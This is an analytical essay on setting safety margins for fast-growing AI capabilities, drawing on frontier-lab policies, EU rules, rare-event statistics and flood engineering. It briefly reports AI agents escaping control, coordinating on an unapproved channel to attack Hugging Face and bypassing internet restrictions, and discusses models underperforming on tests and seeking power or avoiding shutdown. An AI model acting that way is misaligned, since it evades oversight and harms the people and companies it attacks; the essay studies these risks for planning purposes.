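Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and does not use effective compute to trigger tests. Anthropic instead publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4, a report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report could therefore be about seven months old just before the next is published. A horizon that doubles every 131 days would triple in that time.

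Anthropic narrows this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after recognising those risks. How well this works depends on how quickly Anthropic recognises them.

The larger change is in what Anthropic does when a margin runs out. Under earlier versions of the policy, it committed to keeping risk below acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In Version 3, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for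 example if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

This may well be a realistic view of competition, but it calls into question the formula's assumption that the developer will respond within r days. If a competitor's position could lead the developer to continue, the response time has no fixed limit, and no margin is certain to be wide enough. The six-week postponement shows that Anthropic will sometimes delay anyway. According to Mathur, the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and its chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision.

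### Margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes safety margins an explicit part of the decision to release a model. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

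The margin must account for possible capability improvements after the assessment, which the growth term in the formula covers. It must also account for errors in the assessment. The Code's two examples are tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Signatories must also allow for safeguards failing, which the formula leaves out. The Code sets no minimum size and requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

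The requirement to consider historical accuracy is a good one, but developers don't yet have many past forecasts to check. Suppose a developer has made ten forecasts of its next test results and uses the worst underestimate as its safety margin. If its forecasting errors are exchangeable, the next forecast has a 1 in 11 chance of being too low by more than that margin. To reduce that chance to 1 in 20, the developer would need 19 past forecasts, which would take nine and a half years at six-month intervals. Errors from before a change in the tests or the pace of progress may also be poor evidence about the next error.

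Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a model's measured horizon is 5 hours and the next tier begins at 40 hours, three doublings away. The model's successors would reach that tier in about 9 months at a doubling time of 89 days, 13 months at 131 days and 19 months at 196 days. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to 6–26 months, and the developer would need to plan for all of it.

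The estimate can affect what a developer is allowed to do. Under Measure 4.2, signatories must act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, even if it is acceptable now. In the example, a developer that needs eight months to prepare its safeguards would have to start immediately to be ready for the earliest date, and could still be late. The Code doesn't define "soon" or specify which end of the range to use, so two developers with the same forecast could reach different decisions.

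Signatories also choose when to run simpler tests between full assessments. The choice can depend on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute or who has access to the model. Under Measure 7.2 they must tell the EU's AI Office what margins they used and under what foreseeable conditions their case for safety would fail. A developer that relied on a steady doubling time would presumably have to list faster progress among those conditions. This is more useful to a regulator than a statement that the margin is adequate, because the regulator can watch for faster progress.

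### Fixed compute thresholds

The AI Act also uses a fixed threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of its safety chapter wrote that this threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers with the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, or consider measures of capability.

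The chairs were worried about covering too many models. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because a developer can eventually train a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability currently takes 10^26 operations to train, and a regulator sets the threshold at 10^25 to leave a tenfold margin. If efficiency improves E-fold a year, the compute needed falls to the threshold after:

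12 · ln 10 / ln E months

The best-supported value for E in Anthropic's policies is 2.8, which comes from Epoch AI's research on language models and corresponds to the eight-month halving time that Google DeepMind cited. Epoch AI's 95% range for that halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold margin could last from 17 to 47 months. Including Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain from later training raises the combined rate to 8.4. The other rates in the table are only illustrative.

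| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Months until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI, for language models | 27 |
| 3-fold | The same estimate, rounded | 25 |
| 6-fold | Illustration | 15 |
| 8.4-fold | Epoch AI's estimate and Anthropic's informal one | 13 |
| 16-fold | Illustration | 10 |
| 60-fold | Illustration | 7 |

The margin shrinks quickly at any of these rates, and the uncertainty about the rate matters as much as its central value. If a regulator assumed 3-fold growth and reviewed the threshold every two years, the review would come just in time. If the true rate were 8.4-fold, the margin would run out about 11 months before the review. The training total also leaves out inference compute.

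It is hard to correct both problems with a single threshold. If the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, they become ten times as large in about 19 months, so a regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising the threshold. But gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. In the example, raising the threshold to 10^26 would immediately remove the tenfold margin.

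A compute threshold is still practical because developers can estimate the compute for a planned training run before it starts, whereas tests require an existing model. The threshold also creates only a presumption, which the chairs wanted developers to be able to rebut. It works better for deciding which models to examine than as evidence that the models below it are safe.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit on capability

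All of these margins start from a measured capability, which may understate what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed if someone gave it a better prompt, better tools or more computing power.

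The argument is logically correct, and developers accept much of it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to use a version of the model without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities, and to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. It also required some headroom in case someone stole or modified the model and improved it in the following months, though Anthropic said it was very difficult to estimate how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its case for safety.

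In practice, a planner needs only a margin that covers the plausible shortfall, not a strict upper limit. Suppose ordinary tests show a quarter of the horizon that a skilled attacker could get from a model. Each warning then comes two doublings late, or about 262 days if the horizon doubles every 131 days. A fourfold allowance for measurement error corrects this completely as long as the ratio stays the same.

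Testers can help the planner estimate that allowance by retesting an old model with new prompts and tools to see how much its results improve. If several attempts raise the horizon by only 20%, a fourfold hidden gain becomes less plausible, though not impossible. Frequent tests also leave less time for capabilities to grow between measurements and give the developer more past forecasts to check.

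Repeating tests doesn't remove errors they all share. If every team misses the same technique, or a model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, the results will agree but still be too low. The ratio of a model's measured horizon to its true horizon can also change. If it falls from a half this year to a tenth next year, a margin based on this year's ratio will be too small by a factor of five.

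Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy addressed this partly by requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it found this ability increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

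## Whether an absence of past disasters bounds future harm

A developer that can't say exactly how capable its models are may still point out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. This evidence doesn't depend on capability tests, and a simple rule shows how much risk it can exclude.

### The rule of three

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit for large n is:

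p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for use with more than 30 trials. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies the rule to a new hospital policy under which 100 patients had come to no harm, and finds that the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

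For events that can happen at any time, n can be the number of years without an event, and 3/n is then the upper limit on the yearly rate. Three years without an AI catastrophe exclude only rates above about one a year. At that rate, 63% of years would contain at least one catastrophe. If the true rate were one every five years, there would be a 55% chance of three years passing without any, so three clean years are only weak evidence that the rate is even that low. Excluding rates above one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

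The rule of three limits the underlying rate of events, and the number of events in a given future period can be higher than that limit implies. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise treating three as a 95% limit on the number of events in a second run of the same size. They put the confidence in that limit at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest using four instead.

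An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe next year depends on both the past record and what seemed plausible before that record began. If every yearly probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, three years without a catastrophe leave a 20% chance of one in the fourth. Another standard starting assumption gives 12.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use what they know about the risk, because supposedly neutral assumptions can conflict in this way.

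It also warns that using the 95% limit to be cautious can distort later calculations. Suppose a system has ten safeguards, and all ten worked in each of 100 tests. The 95% limit on each safeguard's chance of failure is 3%, and combining the ten limits gives a 26% chance that at least one will fail. But the whole system also passed 100 tests, so the limit on the chance of any failure is 3%.

### Counting deployments instead of years

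A developer can get a much smaller upper limit by counting deployments. If 1,000 deployments have caused no catastrophe, the limit is 0.3% per deployment. But if those deployments took place over three years and continue at the same pace, there will be about 333 next year, and the limit is again about one catastrophe a year. If the developer deploys ten times as often, it rises to about ten a year. The per-deployment limit is more useful to a customer who is adding just one deployment.

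The 0.3% figure also holds only if the deployments are independent and comparable. If they share ten models, and a flaw in a model would affect every deployment of it, the record is closer to ten trials than 1,000, for which the exact limit is 26%. The limit is just as high if the danger comes only from the 1% of customers who want to cause harm, because the record then includes only ten of them.

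### A record long enough to be useful

A long enough record without a disaster can support a very low bound on its yearly risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bounded the risk of human extinction from natural causes, using the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were above 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would be less than a tenth. If it were above about 1 in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. Counting the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

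The record of human survival covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to list them. They also compared the bound with other evidence. Extinction rates for mammals are well below 1 in 87,000 a year, and the fossil record shows about one mass extinction every 30 million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years. That is more often than the bound allows for extinctions, so most such eruptions must be survivable.

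The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humans had no nuclear weapons or advanced AI for almost all of those 200,000 years, so their survival is almost no evidence about the risk from either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. By that estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 bound.

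The record from before modern technology is still of some use when technology makes a natural danger worse. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, using the most conservative bound on the earlier rate, or at least 870, using the lowest. Anyone who doubts the 1 in 1,000 figure can then ask what could have increased the risk that much. This check doesn't work for AI because there is no earlier rate to multiply.

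### Whether survival biases the record

Nobody can observe a past catastrophe that killed all the observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters therefore make the most lethal ones look too rare. In their example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening during some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, on average 500 would have no catastrophe and 50 would have one that people survived. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past, so the survivors' records would understate the true probability by a factor of 5.5. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, no survivor will find one in the record, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such a record deserves no confidence.

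Survivorship bias may affect estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions when these rely on traces left on Earth. Other evidence can reduce this bias. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and that count does not depend on which asteroids have already hit.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories, but survival is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and he argues that these two effects cancel out. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is either 50% or 10%, and humans again have a 10% chance of surviving one. The lower chance of catastrophe makes survival 1.65 times as likely, and makes a history with no catastrophe 1.09 times as likely among survivors. Multiplying the two gives 1.8, the same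 ratio that an observer on Mars, safe from the catastrophe, would get by comparing a 90% chance of a quiet history with a 50% chance.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post whose author is openly unsure of the conclusion, makes a similar argument using Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had, there would be no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who switch guns have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while those who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance. A commenter objected that the calculation should take survival as given, since no one could have observed the alternative. The post answers that the objection works only if there are a large number of inhabited planets and we make a very particular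 choice of which observers to compare.

I find no need to settle the dispute to use the extinction bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far survival bias could distort bounds on the extinction rate drawn from humanity's survival record. They assumed that humans needed some lucky step, such as language, before they could study their own past. If that step could happen at any time, the bias raised their bounds by less than a factor of two, because with a high extinction rate, the few species that reached the step would have done so quickly and would see a short record. The record becomes uninformative only if the step almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

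The dispute matters even less for AI. Even if Thomas is right and three years without a catastrophe count fully as evidence, they rule out only rates above about one a year. They rule out even less if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A count of zero doesn't distinguish a narrow escape from a completely safe result. Jones and colleagues learn more from a test that finds no harmful output by estimating each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A request that produces no harmful output in 1,000 tries may still have a small chance of doing so, and the requests with the highest chances account for much of the risk.

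The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores follow the Gumbel form of the extreme value distribution. The score exceeded by one request in n then rises linearly with the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the riskiest request's chance of producing harmful output, this tenfold increase in requests has multiplied −ln p by two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who only counted harmful outputs would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 requests.

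To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, fitting a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

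The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 34% rate is good for a central estimate but far too high for an upper bound, which would need an extra margin. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models given different instructions would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, though these answers may not predict what a model does when it can act freely.

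Jones and colleagues varied only the number of requests, so they did not test the assumption that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers adapt to a model's defences, and users find new uses for more capable models. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real models answer billions of requests a day. Monitoring real use and repeating the forecast would help with both problems, but an attacker's new technique could still make the latest forecast too low.

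### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

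Suppose that just before the attack an analyst knew that no laboratory's agents had broken into another company for three years. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of one break-in a year, which allows up to a 39% chance of one in the next six months. The attack was consistent with that limit, which was too loose to be much use for planning.

An analyst who counted each agent as a separate trial would have been far more confident. After a million clean runs, the limit would be three break-ins per million runs, so a test with 1,000 agents would have had at most a 0.3% chance of producing even one break-in. That calculation treats the agents as independent, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Once agents can share plans, one agent's discovery can change what all the others do, so the whole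 group is closer to a single trial.

After the attack, the analyst has one event in three years, so the 95% range for the rate runs from about one event every 120 years to nearly two a year. If the analyst also counts the OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September, the range becomes one every 12 years to 2.4 a year.

Both events happened in the last three months of the three-year period. If the rate had been constant, the chance of that would have been 1 in 144. This suggests that the rate has risen, as one would expect if agents are becoming more capable. The evidence is weak, however, because the analyst chose the three-month window after seeing the events, both events involved the same company, and people may have looked harder for problems after July.

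The true number of events is also unknown, so the public count is a minimum. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to find out, among other things, how often similar incidents occurred during training.

Near misses are even weaker evidence of how often a catastrophe will follow. The rate of catastrophes is the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that turn into catastrophes. If five independent near misses have all ended without a catastrophe, that share could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 near misses without a catastrophe. A few incidents can show that a kind of failure is possible and roughly how often it happens, but not that the failures will stay small. Investigators may learn more by finding out what stopped each incident from getting worse, and whether it would also work with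 a more capable model.

### From capability to harm

A more capable model does not necessarily cause more harm, because harm also depends on what people try to do with it, which targets they can reach and how well safeguards work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, therefore describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. It recommends tracing the path from a capability to the harm and estimating the probability of each step.

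Suppose attackers attempt some kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, and each attempt must succeed at five independent steps. The table shows how the number of successful attacks changes with the model and with other factors.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success at each step | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 60% | 78 |
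| Better model, stronger defence at one step | 1,000 | 60% at four steps, 3% at one | 3.9 |
| Better model, fewer reachable targets | 100 | 60% | 7.8 |
| Original model, more people who want to attack | 10,000 | 30% | 24 |

If an attack has five steps, doubling the chance of success at each one multiplies successful attacks by 32 when nothing else changes, but by only 1.6 when defenders greatly strengthen their defenses at one step. If ten times as many people attempt attacks, successful attacks rise tenfold even if the model doesn't improve. Using a capability trend to forecast harm therefore assumes that defenses and the number of attackers stay fixed.

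The steps may not be independent either. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume they are, although an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Suppose the planner doesn't know whether a new AI model will raise the chance of success at every step to 90% or leave it at 30%, and thinks both equally likely. Using the average chance of 60% at each step gives 78 successful attacks a year. But averaging the two possible outcomes gives about 296, because all five steps become easier together or not at all.

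Workshop participants thought many current methods produce something closer to a lower bound on total risk, because each model covers only a few of the ways harm could happen. Such estimates can still help a planner decide which safeguard to improve first, but they are less suitable for setting a safety margin, which needs an upper bound.

Researchers also have little data to check the estimates against. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these risk models have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues say that near misses are poorly documented. Databases of software weaknesses usually don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit them. Researchers can check some steps with controlled trials, such as by measuring how much a model helps novice hackers complete a task. But they can't learn from these trials how many people will attempt a real attack,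 or how defenders will respond.

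## Ways to set margins for a changing process

Engineers and bank regulators also have to prepare for events that have never happened, and they have several ways to set a margin without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Each method still requires an assumption about change, but some methods need a forecast for the rest of the century and others only for the next few years.

### Allowances for projected change

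An *allowance* is a height that planners add to a historical flood level so that the chance of a flood stays the same as conditions change. If planners knew the sea would rise by 0.5 metres, the allowance would be 0.5 metres. When the rise is uncertain, the allowance has to exceed the expected rise, because a rise above the expected amount adds more floods than an equal shortfall prevents.

Buchanan, Kopp and colleagues (2015), in *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise*, calculate the extra height from two inputs, a tide-gauge record and a probability distribution for the local rise. Let N(z) be the expected number of floods a year above height z at the old sea level, and Δ the uncertain rise by some future year. The allowance A is the height that satisfies:

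E[N(z + A − Δ)] = N(z)

Here E is the average over all possible rises, weighted by their probabilities. If N falls exponentially with height and the rise is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the solution is:

A = m + s²/(2σ)

where σ is the scale of the flood distribution. For example, suppose planners on the levee river, which has a scale of 20, expect floods to rise by 50 units in 50 years, with a standard deviation of 20. The allowance is 60 units. If the standard deviation is 40, the allowance is 90, so doubling the uncertainty has quadrupled the extra height from 10 units to 40.

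Across the 71 American tide gauges that Buchanan and colleagues studied, the allowance exceeded the expected sea-level rise by an average of 4 centimetres in 2050 and 60 centimetres in 2100, because the projections become much less certain later in the century. Their method also lets planners account for doubt about the projections by mixing them with a worst case, for which they used the 99.9th percentile. For a structure in Boston that has to last from 2020 to 2100, the allowance is 1.6 metres with full confidence in the projections and 2.5 metres with none. With 90% confidence it is 2.2 metres, which is already two-thirds of the way to the worst case. Even a planner who thinks there is a 90% chance of no rise still needs about half of the full allowance.

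The method assumes that storms stay the same relative to average sea level, so it covers a shift in the whole distribution but does not cover wider variation or a heavier tail. Buchanan and colleagues suggest a further margin for planners who worry about stronger storms.

English planners use a simpler version. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments* gives two main allowances for sea-level rise in the south-east between 2000 and 2125, 1.20 metres, which 30% of the projections exceed, and 1.60 metres, which 5% exceed. Developers of major infrastructure may also have to test their plans against a rise of 1.9 metres by 2100. The 5% is a share of projections, so the chance that the sea will rise by more than 1.60 metres also depends on how good the projections are. The Welsh Government's *Adapting to climate change* (2026) says that the warming it plans for, around 4.3°C by 2100, may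 be considered precautionary, but that this allows for uncertainty in climate models.

### When the change comes from the record

Planners without a physical projection can fit a trend to past extremes, but the allowance depends on the quality of the record. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (Carney, Kantz and Nicol, 2021) fits a model with such trends to 642 Atlantic storms between 1851 and 2019. The model lets the number of storms a year grow exponentially and the distribution of central pressures change over time, and it gives higher maximum wind speeds along the whole coast.

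Other researchers think there are few early storms in the record because there were few ships to see them. If they are right, part of the trend comes from better observation. Carney and colleagues reply that the number of storms also rose after 1965, when there were enough ships to see them, and that the number reaching land rose too. That is a reasonable answer, but some researchers attribute the late rise to an unusual low in the 1980s. An exponential fitted from a low point will overstate future growth.

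Participants at a 2018 workshop of statisticians and flood managers also warned that trends are very sensitive to the choice of start and end dates, and that nobody knew how much non-stationarity mattered compared with having better data (JBA Trust, *Non-stationarity and flooding*, 2018). *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding* (Luxford and Faulkner, 2020) describes a review of 144 articles that found a general consensus that British rainfall and river flows were increasing, but little evidence of how much assuming stationarity changes the results of a flood study. The American guidelines it quotes call adjusting a record for trends "an unresolved problem". Leaving out the trend is an assumption too, as the dispute over stationary models showed, but knowing this doesn't tell a planner which trend to use.

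### Designing for a whole service life

A return level describes a single year, and in a changing climate it differs from year to year. In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) propose that engineers instead choose a period of service and an acceptable chance of failure over that period, then find the flood height that has only that chance of being exceeded during it.

In their example, the location and scale of the yearly flood distribution both grow each year by 0.2% of their initial values. A dike with a 5% chance of flooding during 2015–2064 has to be 11.5 metres high. An engineer who assumed the 2015 climate would last would build it to 10.9 metres, and its true chance of flooding would be about 6.5%. A similar dike for 2065–2114 would need to be 12.6 metres high, so the required height depends on when the dike will be used as well as for how long.

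Rootzén and Katz also show why the return period is a poor measure of risk for a changing process. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, even though the dike's risk during its service life is the same in both cases. Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, likewise recommend replacing the return period with the probability of no failure during the planning period.

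Engineers can spread the risk over the service life in different ways. If the river in the levee example drifts upwards by 1 unit a year, a levee 30 units higher restores the original 39% chance of a flood over 50 years, but most of that risk falls in the later decades. To keep the chance at or below 1% in every year, the levee must be 50 units higher, which cuts the 50-year chance to 17%. For a house in Boston, Buchanan and colleagues calculate a margin of 0.29 metres to meet the 1% standard on average over 2020–2050, and 0.41 metres to still meet it in 2050. The lower figure suits an owner with a fixed period in mind, such as a mortgage, but is much less suitable for a building that people may use for longer.

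### Limits drawn from the mechanism

Dam engineers often try to work out the most rain that a storm could physically produce. Since the 1940s, American agencies have used a standard procedure for this *probable maximum precipitation*, and designers of dams and nuclear plants use the result to calculate the largest flood a structure must withstand. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Analysts take the most extreme storms from a catalogue and decide which of them could have happened over the site.
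2. They scale up each storm's rain as if the air had held as much moisture as it ever could there. If a storm dropped 400 mm from air that held 50 mm of water, and the maximum is 70 mm, the storm counts as 560 mm.
3. They adjust the result for hills and mountains, which affect how much rain falls.

This procedure allows for storms larger than any on record at the site, but it builds them from real storms, as was done for the hypothetical floods on the Mississippi. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) reports that estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on where analysts think a single Pennsylvania storm of July 1942 could have occurred. That storm dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Research has not supported the procedure's assumption that rainfall increases in proportion to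 moisture.

The National Academies propose defining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any given year of a stated climate period. The old definition called it the greatest depth "physically possible", but nobody has made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded the estimates.

It also forces agencies to choose the probability. The yearly chance of exceeding existing estimates seems to range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. More than 16,000 American dams would probably kill people if they failed. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, about two would fail catastrophically every year, which the committee thinks the public would not accept. At 1 in 10 million, about one would fail every 600 years.

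No record is long enough to measure such probabilities, so the committee wants agencies to simulate very large numbers of storms with detailed climate models. It expects this to be feasible within a decade, once the models have been tested against real extremes. In the meantime, the old estimates remain in use. National work on them stopped in 1999, according to the National Academies, and some regions have had no update for more than 60 years. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates*, by the engineering consultancy GZA, gives June 2030 as the earliest date for new estimates, if the government fully funds the work.

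### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test, like the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, starts from a scenario and estimates the losses it would cause. ACT Wiki's *Reverse stress test* describes a test that starts from the failure of the business and looks for circumstances that could cause it. The firm's weak points, rather than the worst slump on record, then determine how severe the scenario is.

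British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the financial crisis. They defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm, which can come well before it runs out of money (Hamilton, 2010, *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*). The PRA Rulebook (2010) required a firm to test its business plan "to failure" and assess how likely the circumstances that would cause failure were. Senior managers had to approve the results, which were meant to help them find and reduce the firm's vulnerabilities.

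The Texas power grid shows how this could work outside banking. Forecasts for the winter of 2020–21 implied that supply would fall short of peak demand if outages exceeded 24,585 megawatts. That is nearly 13 standard deviations above the expected outages in the earlier example with 400 independent units, so a planner looking for a plausible cause would have had to consider something that disabled many units together, such as a severe freeze like the one in 2011. The planner could see that the grid was vulnerable to such freezes without estimating how often they happen.

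A reverse stress test doesn't estimate the probability of failure, which the planner needs to decide how much to spend on protection. Analysts can also fail to think of a cause, and managers may dismiss an uncomfortable scenario as too unlikely. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018) cites a review in which only a few national authorities required reverse stress tests, often just for recovery planning.

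### Plans that wait for a signal

An adaptive plan delays part of the protection until a measured signal reaches a trigger. To set the trigger, planners choose a limit they don't want to pass, then subtract both the change they expect during construction and an allowance for measurement error. They have to forecast only the construction period, which is much shorter than the life of the structure.

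At London's Thames Barrier, a sea-level rise of about 50 centimetres would turn today's 1-in-1,000 flood into a 1-in-100 flood, according to Buchanan and colleagues. If planners want to upgrade before that happens and need 15 years to do it, they have to allow for the rise during those years. The Environment Agency's two allowances for the south-east put the rise in 2036–2065 at 8.7 or 11.3 millimetres a year, or 13 to 17 centimetres in 15 years. The upgrade should therefore start when the sea has risen 37 centimetres on the lower projection or 33 on the higher one. These triggers differ by only 4 centimetres, although the projections differ by 40 centimetres over the period to 2125.

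Planners have to keep the later options open, and that can cost money at the start. The Environment Agency gives the example of setting a development back from a river to leave room for improving the defences later. Planners also need a measurement that shows change early and clearly. Average sea level works well, but flood peaks vary so much that 20 years of them would probably not reveal the drift on the levee river. The instruments have to last as long as the plan, and Luxford and Faulkner recommend maintaining Britain's tide, river and rain gauges.

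### How far the methods carry over to AI

An AI developer can use an allowance as a coastal engineer does, by adding projected growth and its uncertainty to the measured capability, but the developer lacks a credible worst case. Buchanan and colleagues could check their worst case against other estimates of how high the sea could physically rise. An AI planner who gives a 10% weight to "something much faster" has to decide whether that means a tenfold or a thousandfold jump, and that choice may determine most of the allowance.

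Service life carries over more easily. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so the margin only has to last until the model is withdrawn. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can keep a copy. If better tools and techniques raised such a model's time horizon by 30% a year, the horizon would be 3.7 times as long after five years, and the margin at release would have to cover that increase.

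Chips and electricity partly limit how much computation a training run can use. Suppose the largest data centre draws 1 gigawatt, each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second. The site can run 500,000 chips, which could do at most about 4 × 10^27 operations in a 90-day training run. A developer could exceed this by training for longer or linking several sites, but an outsider could estimate by how much.

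Converting that limit into a limit on capability is much harder, just as dam engineers struggle to convert a limit on moisture into a limit on rain. Algorithms keep improving, so the same data centre can produce a more capable model a year later. A limit on chips therefore constrains only one source of progress, and is most useful over periods too short for algorithms to improve much.

Large training runs also take months, so requiring developers to report them in advance would give regulators and safety teams time to prepare. In the earlier example with an 89-day doubling time, a developer that tests every six months and takes 72 days to respond needs a margin that covers 7.2-fold growth. If advance notice let it finish preparing by the time of the test, the margin would have to cover only 4.1-fold growth. But such notice, like Anthropic's old compute trigger, would miss improvements made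 after the main training run.

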